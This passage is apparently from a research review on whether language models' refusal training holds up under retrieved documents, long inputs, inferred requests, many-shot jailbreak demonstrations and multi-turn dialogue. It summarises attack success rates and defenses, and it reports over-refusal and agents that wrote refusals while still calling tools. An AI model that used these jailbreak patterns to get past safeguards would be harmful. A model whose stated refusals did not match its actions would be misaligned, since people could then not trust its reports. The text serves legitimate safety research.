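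Yu and colleagues conclude that the content of the retrieved text matters little. They suggest that retrieval may change how a model interprets its role, from judging whether a request is safe to synthesizing information. But the agent software also includes instructions to search and answer, which are present from the first document onwards, so the drop in refusals between no documents and one document could come from either retrieval or these instructions. Adding safety reminders to the agent's instructions usually restored some of the lost refusals, which suggests that instructions matter.

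### Topic and available answers

To separate these causes, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, chose the documents instead of using a retriever. They asked five open models 346 harmful questions under four conditions: no documents, random documents on harmless subjects, documents on the right topic that didn't answer the question, and a document that answered it. The table shows how often each model's reply contained the expected harmful answer.

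| Model | None | Random | On-topic | Exact answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 25.7% | 2.0% | 8.7% | 74.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.4% | 0.3% | 4.3% | 41.3% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 26.0% | 0.9% | 18.8% | 90.7% |
| Phi-4 14B | 10.4% | 3.2% | 12.7% | 41.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 15.9% | 2.3% | 17.3% | 82.9% |

These figures measure accuracy, but three safety classifiers also voted on whether each reply was unsafe. By that measure too, all five models were least safe with the exact answer and safest with random documents. Length can't explain why the exact-answer condition was worst, since it used one document while the other two usually used three. But the document also gave the models information they may not have had. On harmless questions, the same models' accuracy rose from under 10% without documents to over 82% with the right one, so part of the increase on harmful questions comes from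 greater ability to answer rather than greater willingness.

The on-topic condition is more informative about refusal because its documents don't supply the answer. By the classifiers' vote, Gemma, Llama and Ministral were about as safe as they were without documents, or safer. Phi-4 was slightly less safe, and Qwen was clearly less safe. Qwen's accuracy hardly changed, so its extra unsafe replies probably contained harmful material other than the expected answer. In one example, Qwen noted that the documents lacked the information and then answered from its own knowledge, although it had refused the same question outright without documents.

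Indira Saravanan and Fraser conclude from the condition with random documents that length alone does not make models unsafe. That conclusion is reasonable for harmful output, but the condition provides weaker evidence about refusal. The prompt told models to answer only from the documents, so a model given irrelevant documents had a reason to decline that was unrelated to harm. Phi-4 refused one question as harmful when it came alone, but with random documents it declined the same question because the documents were about gardening. Refusals of this second kind became more common with on-topic documents and more common still with random ones. They keep the user from getting harmful help, but they don't show that the refusal behavior learned in safety training still works.

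Even documents that argue against a harmful act can make a model more likely to help with it. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, paired 320 harmful requests with 1,405 real web pages and rated each page on a scale from opposing the act to enabling it. Pages with warnings or counterarguments increased harmful compliance by 25% on average compared with no page. This seems to conflict with the on-topic results above, but the prompts and models differ. Nawal and colleagues asked models to respond based on the page but didn't forbid other knowledge, so models had less reason to decline when the page lacked the answer. Four of their eight models belong to the Qwen 2.5 family, as does the one model that became clearly less safe with on-topic documents in *RAG-Safety-Bench*.

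The same study varied how the page reached the model. A judge scored replies from 1 (a safe refusal) to 5 (full harmful compliance). The average was 2.47 when the page was already in the prompt, 2.66 when the model had to fetch it to answer the harmful request, and 2.44 when the model fetched it in one turn and received the harmful request in the next. Nawal and colleagues attribute the higher score of 2.66 to the model's commitment to a task it has already begun. The harmless first turn may also have lowered the two-turn average, since Jordan found that one harmless exchange made all nine models in that study less compliant. These differences are small compared with the effects of providing an exact answer.

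### Refusing in words and in actions

An agent can also refuse by not fetching the document. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, gave seven open models a web address along with either a harmful request or a request to summarize the page. Depending on the model, they fetched the page for 95% to 100% of the summary requests and 8% to 90% of the harmful ones. When the models didn't fetch the page, it was therefore mostly because of the request, rather than because they couldn't use the tool.

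What a model wrote often didn't match what it did. When models called the page-fetching tool for a harmful request, they also wrote a refusal 33.6% of the time. The reverse also happened. Mistral 7B opened the page for only 7.8% of harmful requests, but gave harmful answers to another 59.5% without opening it. Fetching a page does little damage by itself, but the same mismatch would be more serious with a tool that sends messages or makes payments.

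Nawal and colleagues then fine-tuned models to refuse the same requests in plain text. In three combinations of model and training recipe, the models made fewer harmful calls and still used the tool for harmless requests. This is direct evidence that refusal training partly transfers across structures, from refusing in words to withholding an action. The evidence is limited because the researchers ran each recipe only once, and some unsafe calls remained.

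Refusals can fall without a rise in harm. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) compares scientific agents with the language models they run on. Several large increases in attack success rate came with fewer explicit refusals, but one agent, DrugAgent, averaged a refusal rate of only 8.7% and an attack success rate of 1.3%. Most of its replies were evidently neither refusals nor harmful enough to count as successful attacks.

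### Harmful documents and harmless questions

Documents can also cause over-refusal. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation*, built a test called RAGRefuse that combines harmless and harmful questions with three, five or seven passages. The passages in a set are all harmless, all harmful, or a mix of the two in various orders. Llama 3.1 8B refused 53.4% of the harmless questions, while Qwen1.5 7B refused 4.7%.

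Sets of harmless passages had little effect on the Llama model's refusals. Refusals increased steeply with the number of harmful passages, and mixtures such as one harmful passage between two harmless ones doubled the rate. For a fixed pattern, going from three passages to seven increased refusals by roughly 20–25%. Chemistry questions drew the most refusals, followed by medical and legal ones. Most patterns change both the number and the order of harmful passages, so the effect of order alone is less clear.

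This pattern suggests that the model reacts partly to the surrounding text and not only to what the user asks. But some of the refusals may reflect missing information, as they did with random documents in *RAG-Safety-Bench*. The prompt again told models to answer only from the passages, and replacing a harmless passage with a harmful one removes information the model could have used.

Making retrieval safer doesn't have to cause over-refusal. *SafeSearch* (2025) trained a search agent built on Qwen 2.5 7B with rewards for both safety and helpfulness. The agent refused less than 15% of 300 prompts from OR-Bench, an over-refusal benchmark. Without the helpfulness reward, it refused more than twice as often. WildJailbreak's harmless prompts also reduced over-refusal.

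### Long inputs and the position of the request

Retrieved paragraphs are shorter than the reports, books and records of past actions that models now process. Many-shot prompts, made up mainly of worked examples, can be just as long, but they combine the effect of length with that of in-context learning. The *LongSafety* benchmark (Lu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) uses ordinary web documents instead. It contains 1,543 risky instructions that people wrote for particular texts, which average 5,424 words. A separate training dataset has the same name.

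Lu and colleagues gave each of 16 models the instruction once before the text and once after it. A case counted as safe only if both replies were safe, whereas the test without the text used a single reply. This makes the test with the text harder to pass even if length has no effect. If a model is safe at rate s in each position, the share of cases safe in both is at least 2s − 1, and is s² if the two results are independent. The table applies these formulas to four models, taking s from the test without the text.

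| Model | Safe without the text | Safe in both positions | Minimum if the text has no effect | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.0% | 76.8% | 88.0% | 88.4% |
| GPT-4o | 73.7% | 40.4% | 47.4% | 54.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.2% | 13.4% | 48.4% | 55.1% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 44.7% | 20.1% | 0% | 20.0% |

The first three models scored below the minimum, so the scoring rule can't fully explain their decline, but it could explain all of Mixtral's. The results without the text may also make the models look safer than they are. An instruction to summarize or rewrite a text makes little sense when there is no text, and a model that can't do the task will usually give a safe reply. Some of the decline may therefore come from the change in task rather than a loss of refusal.

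Two further experiments compared the effects of topic and length. In the first, Lu and colleagues took 400 instructions and paired each with its original text, an unrelated text and random words, all the same length. Two GPT-4o models and two Llama 3.1 models were all least safe with the original text, though safety varied more across the three kinds of text for the GPT-4o models than for the Llama models. Because the lengths match, this is better evidence for an effect of topic than most retrieval comparisons provide.

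The second experiment lengthened the text, starting with the paragraphs most relevant to the safety topic. The Llama models became steadily less safe as the text grew. The GPT-4o models became much less safe with the first 500 words and then changed little. Because the later paragraphs were less relevant, the experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of length from that of topic. Still, the GPT-4o results suggest that a short relevant passage can cause most of the drop in safety.

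Refusal rates can rise or fall at much greater lengths. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) gave four agents multi-step tasks from AgentHarm, a benchmark with simulated tools, and added up to 200,000 tokens of padding. With random tokens after the task, GPT-4.1 nano's refusal rate on harmful tasks rose from about 5% to 40%. Grok 4 Fast's rate fell from about 80% to about 10% according to the abstract, but only to half the original rate according to the results section. GPT-5 kept refusing at a high rate with up to 150,000 tokens of padding.

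These changes are hard to interpret because both models also did worse on the harmless tasks. GPT-4.1 nano's score on them fell from 80% to 40%, so many of its new refusals may have come from confusion. Grok 4 Fast's score fell to zero at 200,000 tokens, and its performance on harmful tasks also dropped sharply. It refused less often, but it could no longer do what the user asked. Neither result is good evidence about whether safety training transfers to long inputs, although both show that a refusal rate measured on short prompts may not hold for longer ones.

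Position had a clearer effect on ability than on refusal. For both GPT-4.1 nano and Grok 4 Fast, performance on harmful tasks declined more slowly when the padding came before the task than when it came after. Hadeliya and colleagues suggest that padding after the task makes a model attend to an instruction far from the point where it has to act. This differs from the effect in lists of questions, where putting the harmful question last reduced harmful replies. Hadeliya and colleagues also found that a small share of refusals came only after the agent had begun using its tools, which may be too late to prevent all the harm.

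### Requests that a model has to infer

Length has much less effect when the harmful request is plain. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* tested 15 models on 100 harmful aims, stated whole or scattered in fragments within book passages of up to 64,000 tokens. A reply counted as unsafe only if it fully served the aim. The table gives the average share of safe replies.

| Added text | Aim stated outright | Aim inferred |
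|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 55% |
| 16,000 tokens | 96% | 43% |
| 64,000 tokens | 95% | 42% |

Adding unrelated text barely changed the average safety rate for stated aims. This is fairly strong evidence that refusals don't generally fail in long inputs, but the result doesn't hold for every model. Gemini 3 Flash was safe on all the stated aims without added text but on only 55% of them at 64,000 tokens. Some replies may also have been safe only because the model didn't find the request. OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b found a harmless aim stated in 64,000 tokens of text only 75% of the time.

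The larger gap is between stated and inferred aims, and it is 45 points even without added text. Poor comprehension is unlikely to explain it, because at 64,000 tokens gpt-oss-20b correctly inferred 95% to 100% of comparable harmless aims but gave safe replies to only 40% to 53% of the harmful ones. Under Broomfield and colleagues' definition, failing to refuse when the aim must be inferred counts as a structural failure if that version of the request has the same meaning as the stated one. However, inferring an aim is also harder than reading one.

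With 16,000 tokens of added text, gpt-oss-20b's share of safe replies to inferred aims rose from 7% at low reasoning effort to 60% at medium and 76% at high. Judging by the model's written reasoning, 72.7% of all replies at low effort were unsafe ones in which it had combined the information without recognizing the aim as harmful, compared with 13.0% at high effort. This suggests that the model often fails to recognize the harm but can refuse once it has recognized it. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because the written reasoning may not reflect everything that affects the reply.

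The same study found that safety training on a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model carried over only partly to inferred aims. Two safety-trained versions were safe on every stated aim, compared with 72% for the original. On inferred aims, they were safe 82.3% and 55.0% of the time, compared with 34.2% for the original. But over-refusal on a separate set of harmless prompts rose from 1.6% to 41.2% and 36.4%, so some of the apparent transfer may be a general increase in caution.

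## Experiments that add demonstrations to the prompt

Like documents, demonstrations add text around a request, but they also show the model how to behave. If a model stops refusing after many demonstrations of harmful compliance, the cause could be a gap in what refusal training covered or a conflict between competing objectives. Varying the number of demonstrations helps researchers distinguish these causes by comparing how fast refusal weakens as demonstrations are added, before and after different kinds of training.

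### A power law in the number of demonstrations

*Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) tested language models on prompts containing up to 256 demonstrations of undesirable behaviour, followed by a new request. The table shows how often Claude 2.0, an Anthropic model from 2023, gave harmful replies to four kinds of harmful request.

| Demonstrations | Violence and hate | Deception | Discrimination | Regulated content |
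|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| 8 | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| 32 | 3.9% | 18.4% | 8.2% | 11.7% |
| 128 | 28.9% | 51.2% | 64.5% | 39.8% |
| 205 | 39.1% | 72.7% | 67.6% | 57.4% |

A test that stopped at eight demonstrations would have found almost nothing wrong, but the negative log-likelihood of a harmful reply was already falling. It followed a power law:

E[−log P(harmful reply | n demonstrations)] = C·n^(−α) + K

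The left side averages (E) this measure over many requests and sets of demonstrations, and lower values mean harmful replies are more likely. On the right, n is the number of demonstrations, and K is the value the curve falls toward as n grows. C is the curve's height above K at one demonstration. The exponent α sets how fast the curve falls, because each doubling of n multiplies the part above K by 2^(−α).

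When K is zero, taking logarithms gives log C − α log n, which is a straight line on a plot with logarithmic axes, so researchers call C the intercept and α the slope. A higher intercept makes a model safer, and a steeper slope makes its refusals weaken faster. Anil and colleagues also use the intercept as a measure of behaviour with no demonstrations, but this is only approximate because the formula is undefined at n = 0.

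Harmless in-context learning also follows a power law. Anil and colleagues tested the pretrained model behind Claude 2.0 on six sets of ordinary questions, including trivia and common-sense reasoning, and found this pattern in the negative log-likelihood of the target answers, which fell as demonstrations were added. Anthropic's summary of the research, *Many-shot jailbreaking*, suggests that the weakening of refusal is a special case of in-context learning. If so, training that stops a model from learning harmful patterns in a prompt could also make it worse at learning useful ones. But the shared curve is only modest evidence of a shared mechanism, since different processes can produce power laws.

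Anil and colleagues analysed one such process in a simplified model, where part of the network averages one vector from each demonstration and passes the average on. With n demonstrations, the variance of that average around its long-run value shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so the expected probability of a harmful reply approaches its limit at the same rate. This makes a power law plausible, but the exponent in the model is always 1, whereas the fitted exponents vary. A Bayesian account, in which each demonstration is evidence about how the assistant behaves, can also explain the curve.

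Within the Claude 2.0 family, larger models learned faster in context on many tasks, with steeper slopes. This agrees with Wei and colleagues' expectation that scale alone won't fix refusal failures. However, all these models are old, and newer ones may have been trained to address this problem.

### Why the slope matters more than the intercept

Suppose a model starts to give harmful replies once the negative log-likelihood falls to a threshold T. With K = 0, the number of demonstrations this takes is

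n* = (C / T)^(1/α)

The table uses invented values with T = 1.0.

| Intercept C | Slope α | Demonstrations needed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.3 | about 100 |
| 8 | 0.3 | 1,024 |
| 4 | 0.15 | about 10,300 |

Doubling the intercept multiplies the number of demonstrations needed to make the model fail by 2^(1/α), about ten here, while halving the slope squares that number. The model still fails after either change if the prompt is long enough, but with a smaller slope this requires many more demonstrations. The model would stay safe with any number of demonstrations only if the slope were zero or the floor K were above the threshold.

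A higher intercept can still be enough in practice, because every model has a limit on prompt length. A model with room for 500 demonstrations never reaches the threshold with C = 8 and α = 0.3, but it does with C = 4. Anil and colleagues accept this argument for models with limited context, but they warn that other features of a prompt can lower the intercept again, which would remove much of the safety margin.

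### What the demonstrations contain

The effect of demonstrations depends on their topics as well as their number. When Anil and colleagues tested requests about deception, demonstrations that were all about discrimination had little effect, but a varied set that left out deception was about as effective as the standard set. The model therefore seems to generalize compliance to a new topic only when the demonstrations cover several topics. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, found that prompt length mattered more than the topic or harmfulness of the demonstrations. However, most of their prompts also contained an instruction meant to weaken refusals, so this may not hold for demonstrations alone.

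Dai and Patel (2026) ran a more controlled comparison in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*. They mixed demonstrations of harmful compliance with ordinary helpful exchanges, using up to 128 in total, and then asked 1,404 harmful questions from public benchmarks. With the total held constant, compliance rose with the share of harmful demonstrations in Gemma 4 31B (a 2026 model from Google), Olmo 3.1 32B and Llama 3.1 8B. If these models had learned only that "the assistant complies", changing the mixture would have had no effect. In gpt-oss-20b, compliance stayed low whatever the mixture.

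To measure the effect of the harmless demonstrations, Dai and Patel fitted the equation

log[p / (1 − p)] = β₀ + β₁ log(N_h + 1) + β₂ log(N_b + 1)

where p is the probability of compliance, N_h is the number of harmful demonstrations and N_b the number of harmless ones. A negative β₂ means that harmless demonstrations reduce compliance with the harmful question. The last column below applies the fitted equation to the addition of 31 harmless demonstrations to a prompt that had none.

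| Model | β₂ | Odds of compliance multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.201 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.178 | 0.54 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | −0.012 (not significant) | 0.96 |
| gpt-oss-20b | +0.032 | 1.12 |

Adding harmless demonstrations to the prompt halved the odds of compliance in Gemma and nearly halved them in Llama. Harmless demonstrations also lengthen the prompt and add turns, so length and extra turns can't explain why harmful demonstrations increase compliance. Jordan similarly found that a single harmless exchange made all nine commercial models less compliant. However, Dai and Patel counted a reply as compliant whenever an automatic classifier didn't label it a refusal, so some of the replies they counted may have been harmless.

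Olmo's developers release versions from different stages of training, which allowed Dai and Patel to see when this behaviour appeared. After supervised fine-tuning alone, β₂ was +0.092, so 31 harmless demonstrations raised the odds of harmful compliance by about 38%. After preference training the effect was no longer detectable, and it didn't return after reinforcement learning. Before preference training, refusal seems to depend partly on how cooperative the model is in general. The comparison doesn't show which part of the preference data changed this, and it covers only one family of models.

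A model can copy the form of the demonstrations without copying their compliance. In another test, Dai and Patel started every demonstrated answer with the same neutral word. Llama 3.1 8B still opened 86.9% of its refusals to the final question with that word. Gemma 4 almost never copied a demonstrated opening when it refused.

The order of the demonstrations also affects compliance. With 32 harmful and 32 harmless demonstrations, rearranging them changed compliance by about 35 percentage points in Gemma, 19 in Llama and 13 in Olmo. Compliance was highest when the harmful ones came last. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* that a demonstration of refusal also has more influence near the end. On Llama 3.1 8B, many harmful demonstrations produced an attack success rate of 63.5%. Adding one refused request lowered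 this to 58.0% when it was placed at the start, 42.5% in the middle, and 4.2% at the end, after the user's question.

That experiment did not change the model's weights, so the model must still have been able to refuse. It did not start refusing questions in general, since its score on school mathematics problems went from 78.1 to 77.8 and its over-refusal rate on one benchmark went from 9.0% to 9.2%. Anil and colleagues had earlier found that placing refusals at the start of a 205-demonstration prompt reduced harmful replies only from 61% to 54%, which fits the same pattern.

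Changing the role tags, the markers that separate the user's text from the model's, had a different effect. When Anil and colleagues did this, the intercept moved but the slope hardly changed. Harmful replies became more likely, perhaps because the safety data contained only the standard tags, which would be a case of mismatched generalization. The nearly unchanged slope suggests that the model learned from the demonstrations at about the same rate once it had adapted to the new format.

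### Training that raised the intercept

Anil and colleagues first measured how ordinary alignment training changed the power law. Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning both raised the intercept, so harmful replies became less likely when the prompt had few demonstrations, but neither reduced the slope. With more of the same training, a model would therefore need more demonstrations before it failed, but enough of them would still make it fail.

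They then added the missing input structure to the training data. The new examples contained one to ten demonstrations, covering every combination of harmless and harmful questions and answers, and always ended in a harmless reply. The tests used up to 30 demonstrations. Again, the intercept rose and the slope for harmful behaviour changed little.

The slope for harmless behaviour did change. After enough training, harmless demonstrations no longer made a harmless reply more likely, presumably because the model already gave such replies without them. Harmful demonstrations still made harmful replies more likely. Training had taught the model to reply harmlessly by default, but not to ignore harmful demonstrations in the prompt.

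Reinforcement learning gave a similar result. The researchers started with a smaller version of Claude 2.0 that had not yet undergone reinforcement learning, and replaced the usual harmlessness prompts with prompts containing up to ten demonstrations. A preference model scored the replies and penalized harmful ones. The intercept rose, but the slope stayed the same. Changing the share of these prompts in the training mix, up to half, made no qualitative difference. The researchers saw no significant change in the floor K either.

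On this evidence, including short runs of demonstrations in refusal training makes the model safer at every length tested, but refusal still weakens at the same rate as before when more demonstrations are added.

### Training that flattened the slope

Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) reached a more optimistic conclusion in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which Meta had already trained to refuse, on about 4,000 examples. Some contained 8 to 49 answers to harmful questions, or 8 to 65 insulting replies to ordinary questions, followed by a reply that broke the pattern. Half of these used altered role tags instead of the standard ones. The rest were harmless conversations of up to 40 exchanges and a small set of number-sequence tasks, which they included so that the model could still learn from examples in its prompt.

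In tests with up to 48 demonstrations, the slope for harmful replies became much flatter and often disappeared. The researchers also had two other language models judge whether the replies were appropriate. The table shows the percentage of replies that Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged appropriate, out of 100 per condition. The longest prompts had 48 demonstrations, except in the third set of harmful questions, where they had 28.

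| Test set | Original, 4 shots | Fine-tuned, 4 shots | Original, longest | Fine-tuned, longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions 1 | 96% | 98% | 56% | 98% |
| Harmful questions 2 | 94% | 100% | 71% | 99% |
| Harmful questions 3 | 97% | 93% | 79% | 96% |
| Insults | 58% | 98% | 4% | 100% |

GPT-4 Turbo, the other judge, gave figures within three points of these. The second and third sets of harmful questions came from sources outside the training data, so the improvement carried over to new content. Every test with 8 to 48 demonstrations fell within the range that the training covered, so these results are not evidence that the improvement also carries over to longer prompts.

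The fine-tuning had only small drawbacks. Over-refusal fell significantly on 200 harmless prompts from OR-Bench, while refusal of 200 harmful prompts stayed about the same or rose slightly. The fine-tuned model also did as well as the original at labelling digits as odd or even, a task it could learn only from examples in the prompt. This is evidence that a model can resist harmful demonstrations without losing useful in-context learning. In long harmless conversations, judges found both models' replies acceptable but preferred the original's style. On one set of these conversations, Claude 3.5 Sonnet preferred the original 52% of the time and the fine-tuned model 23%.

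Altered role tags also had a different effect than in the earlier study. With 48 demonstrations, they raised the original model's share of appropriate replies to the first set of harmful questions from 56% to 99%. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that an 8-billion-parameter model has trouble reading unfamiliar tags. That may be part of the reason, but not all of it. On the insults test with altered tags, Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged only 27% of the original model's replies appropriate, so the model must often have been able to follow the pattern.

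### Possible reasons for the disagreement

The two training studies differ most clearly in the number of demonstrations. Anil and colleagues trained on up to 10 and tested on up to 30, whereas Ackerman and Panickssery trained on up to 49 or 65 and tested on up to 48. The results from Anil and colleagues count against the explanation that training flattens the curve only over the range it covers, because their tests included that range. On a logarithmic scale, the range from 1 to 10 demonstrations makes up about two-thirds of the range from 1 to 30, so if training had flattened the curve there, the fitted slope should have fallen noticeably, but it didn't.

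Longer training prompts might still help for other reasons. Reinforcement learning can penalize only the harmful replies that the model produces, and prompts with few demonstrations may elicit too few of them. With eight demonstrations, Claude 2.0 gave harmful replies to at most about 1% of harmful requests, although the version that Anil and colleagues trained was probably less resistant. In supervised fine-tuning, a model may fit short prompts by raising its general preference for safe replies, while long prompts require it to discount the demonstrations. Neither study tests these explanations.

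Ackerman and Panickssery attribute the difference to the altered role tags in their training data, and report that without examples with altered tags, the fine-tuned model did not generalize beyond its training set. Training on varied tags could plausibly teach a model to disregard the pattern in any format. That explanation doesn't account for why Anil and colleagues found a steep slope even on prompts that resembled their training examples, where unfamiliar tags shouldn't have been a problem.

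The starting models also differ. Anil and colleagues ran their targeted reinforcement learning on a version of Claude 2.0 that hadn't finished alignment training, while Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had finished it. Meta's technical report, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), describes fine-tuning on examples of safe behaviour after unsafe demonstrations, and says this largely neutralized the demonstrations' effect even at 256 shots. The "untuned" model may therefore have had relevant training already, and 4,000 more examples may have strengthened a behaviour that it had partly learned. But that model's poor results at 48 demonstrations suggest that any earlier training hadn't carried over well to these prompts. The differences that Dai and Patel found between stages of Olmo's training also suggest that the starting model matters.

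The loss, which training tries to reduce, is a less likely explanation. Ackerman and Panickssery computed it only on the final safe reply, and the supervised training by Anil and colleagues also aimed to make a harmless final reply more likely. However, the choice of loss can affect the slope. In a side experiment, Ackerman and Panickssery also computed the loss on some of the undesirable replies in the prompt, to help the model distinguish those replies from its own. The slopes became much flatter, but they abandoned the method because it might teach the model the undesirable behaviour.

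Part of the disagreement could come from how the studies describe the curve. Ackerman and Panickssery fitted straight lines, which can't distinguish a smaller α from a higher floor K. Suppose training raises K from 0 to 4 but leaves C at 4 and α at 0.3. Between 1 and 48 demonstrations, the negative log-likelihood then falls from 4.0 to 1.3 before training and from 8.0 to 5.3 afterwards. On logarithmic axes, the line between the endpoints has a slope of 0.30 before and 0.11 after, although α hasn't changed. Either a smaller α or a higher floor would make the model safer within the tested range. They would differ at much larger numbers of demonstrations, because only the floor permanently limits how far the negative log-likelihood can fall.

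Tests with longer prompts would therefore be valuable. For the first set of harmful questions, Ackerman and Panickssery estimate that the original model starts to give harmful replies at a negative log-likelihood of about 1.0. (This is presumably an average per token, since a total of 1.0 would give one exact wording of a whole reply a 37% chance, which seems too high.) They project that the fine-tuned model would reach this level at about 256 demonstrations if its remaining slope continued. They treat that many as too long for the model's context window, which they give as 8,192 tokens. However, Kim, Lee and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 models on prompts of up to 128,000 tokens, so it should be possible to test the projection on the same model.

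The experiment most likely to settle the disagreement would train four copies of one model on the same questions and the same number of examples. Two copies would train on prompts with at most ten demonstrations, and two on prompts with up to 49. Within each pair, one copy's prompts would use only standard role tags, and the other's would also include altered ones. Researchers would then test every copy on 0 to several hundred demonstrations, fit C, α and K together, and check harmless tasks at the same lengths.

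If the curves for both copies with varied tags stayed flat far beyond their training range and the other two didn't, Ackerman and Panickssery's explanation would probably be right. If each curve stayed flat only up to the length of the longest training prompt, the safety data would have to cover the full range of demonstrations that a model might be given. If all four stayed flat, the starting model would more likely be the explanation, and repeating the experiment on Olmo's successive versions could test that.

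### Results on newer models

Newer models differ widely in how they respond to demonstrations. Chen, Zhang and colleagues measured attack success rates with 32 to 256 harmful demonstrations. The rates for Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 rose with the number of demonstrations, but reached only 10.7% and 12.1% at 256. Qwen 2.5 7B's rate rose from 22.0% to 39.5%. Llama 3.1 8B reached its highest rate, 63.5%, at 64 demonstrations, so adding more doesn't always make a model less safe. These rates are hard to compare with Meta's claim about 256 demonstrations because the test questions, demonstrations and judges may differ.

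It is also unclear how many demonstrations some of the results used. The study's main comparison reports 39.5% for Qwen, the same figure as a result at 32 demonstrations. This uncertainty matters for estimating how results change with the number of demonstrations, but less for comparing training methods under the same conditions.

The low compliance of gpt-oss-20b in Dai and Patel's tests shows that a fairly small model can resist 128 harmful demonstrations. Dai and Patel suggest that OpenAI trained it on such prompts. If so, the model resisted a structure it had already seen rather than generalizing to a new one, but OpenAI hasn't published the data needed to check this. Gemma 4 is newer but was strongly affected, so newer models aren't necessarily more resistant. Neither 2026 study fitted the power law to current models, so it is unclear whether developers have reduced the slope or only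 raised the intercept enough to pass tests of this length.

Training on conversations may also help models resist harmful demonstrations in the prompt. Chen, Zhang and colleagues tested MTSA and MUSE, which fine-tune models to stay safe over several turns of conversation. The table shows how often attacks with many harmful demonstrations succeeded on harmful requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark.

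| Model | No added training | MTSA | MUSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.5% | 28.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 39.5% | 16.5% | 14.5% |

Both methods more than halved the rate on both models. If their training data contained no long runs of harmful demonstrations, this drop is partial structural transfer from one axis to another. Some of the drop may instead come from a general increase in caution. On XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones, MUSE raised the over-refusal rate from 9.0% to 28.0% for Llama and from 19.3% to 25.6% for Qwen.

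## Training experiments with single-turn and multi-turn data

Training experiments are stronger evidence about structural transfer than tests of finished models, because the researchers choose the safety data and know which structures they contain. For conversations, a complete experiment would train one copy of a model on single messages and another on multi-turn dialogues, then test both copies on both structures. Suppose the model scores S₀ on a set of dialogues before training, S₁ after single-turn training and S₂ after multi-turn training. The share of the multi-turn gain that single-turn data also produce is then

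(S₁ − S₀) / (S₂ − S₀)

A value of 0 means no structural transfer, and 1 means that single-turn data work as well as dialogues. The same ratio can measure transfer in the other direction, from dialogues to single messages.

Even in these experiments, the researchers don't know everything about the training data, because most of the experiments start from released models that companies had already trained to refuse.

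### From single messages to conversations

*SaFeR-Steer* trained and tested two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, a model that takes images as well as text. The tests were five sets of single prompts and five sets of dialogues. The dialogues averaged about six turns and usually became risky only after a harmless opening. The table shows the 3-billion-parameter model's average safety scores, as percentages of test cases passed. TIS, SPA-VL and SaFeR-VLM are earlier methods that train on single-turn data.

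| Training | Single prompts | Dialogues |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 48.3 | 12.6 |
| TIS | 73.2 | 26.9 |
| SPA-VL | 73.5 | 23.8 |
| SaFeR-VLM | 72.0 | 32.4 |
| Multi-turn supervised examples | 79.9 | 41.6 |
| The same, then multi-turn reinforcement learning | 81.8 | 55.6 |

Different pass rules could account for much of the drop from about 73% on single prompts to between 24% and 27% on dialogues, even if conversation had no effect on the model. A judge model scored each reply from −3 to 3. A single prompt passed only with a 3, while a dialogue passed if its turns averaged at least 2.8. If a model scored 3 on 73% of turns and 2 on the rest, independently of earlier turns, a six-turn dialogue would pass only if at most one turn scored 2. The probability of that is 0.73⁶ + 6 × 0.27 × 0.73⁵, or about 49%. If every weaker reply scored 1 or less, the pass rate would be 0.73⁶, or about 15%.

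A case can also fail without the response being harmful. Under the judge's instructions, only firm, neutral and concise refusals get a 3. A correct refusal that lectures the user gets a 2, and a bare refusal gets a 0.

Dialogue scores can be compared with each other because they share a pass rule, which differs from the one for single prompts. Two single-turn methods, TIS and SPA-VL, roughly doubled the untrained model's dialogue score of 12.6, so single-turn training partly transferred to dialogues. MMDPO, also a single-turn method, raised the single-prompt score from 48.3 to 60.0 but the dialogue score only from 12.6 to 13.1.

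Results for the 7-billion-parameter model, however, show that single-turn training can work quite well on dialogues. The model's dialogue score started at 24.7 and rose to about 37 with TIS or SPA-VL. It reached 55.2 with SaFeR-VLM, which trains a model to reason about safety. That is higher than the 50.3 from multi-turn supervised examples alone, but lower than the 64.9 from the full multi-turn method. These methods differ in content and training objectives as well as in structure, so the scores don't isolate the effect of structure.

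### The same training with and without conversations

A second experiment in *SaFeR-Steer* better isolates the effect of structure. The researchers trained the smaller model on either single-turn or multi-turn data, first with supervised examples and then with reinforcement learning (RL). The table shows the model's safety scores on the five sets of dialogues.

| Test set | No added training | Single-turn supervised | Single-turn supervised and RL | Multi-turn supervised | Multi-turn supervised and RL |
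|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beaver | 21.8 | 30.6 | 27.7 | 39.4 | 50.3 |
| MMSafe | 4.9 | 18.3 | 6.3 | 50.4 | 69.0 |
| VLS | 11.8 | 24.9 | 15.4 | 34.3 | 54.4 |
| SPA | 14.9 | 18.7 | 19.5 | 48.7 | 54.8 |
| DyS | 9.4 | 16.3 | 16.8 | 35.2 | 49.4 |
| Average | 12.6 | 21.8 | 17.1 | 41.6 | 55.6 |

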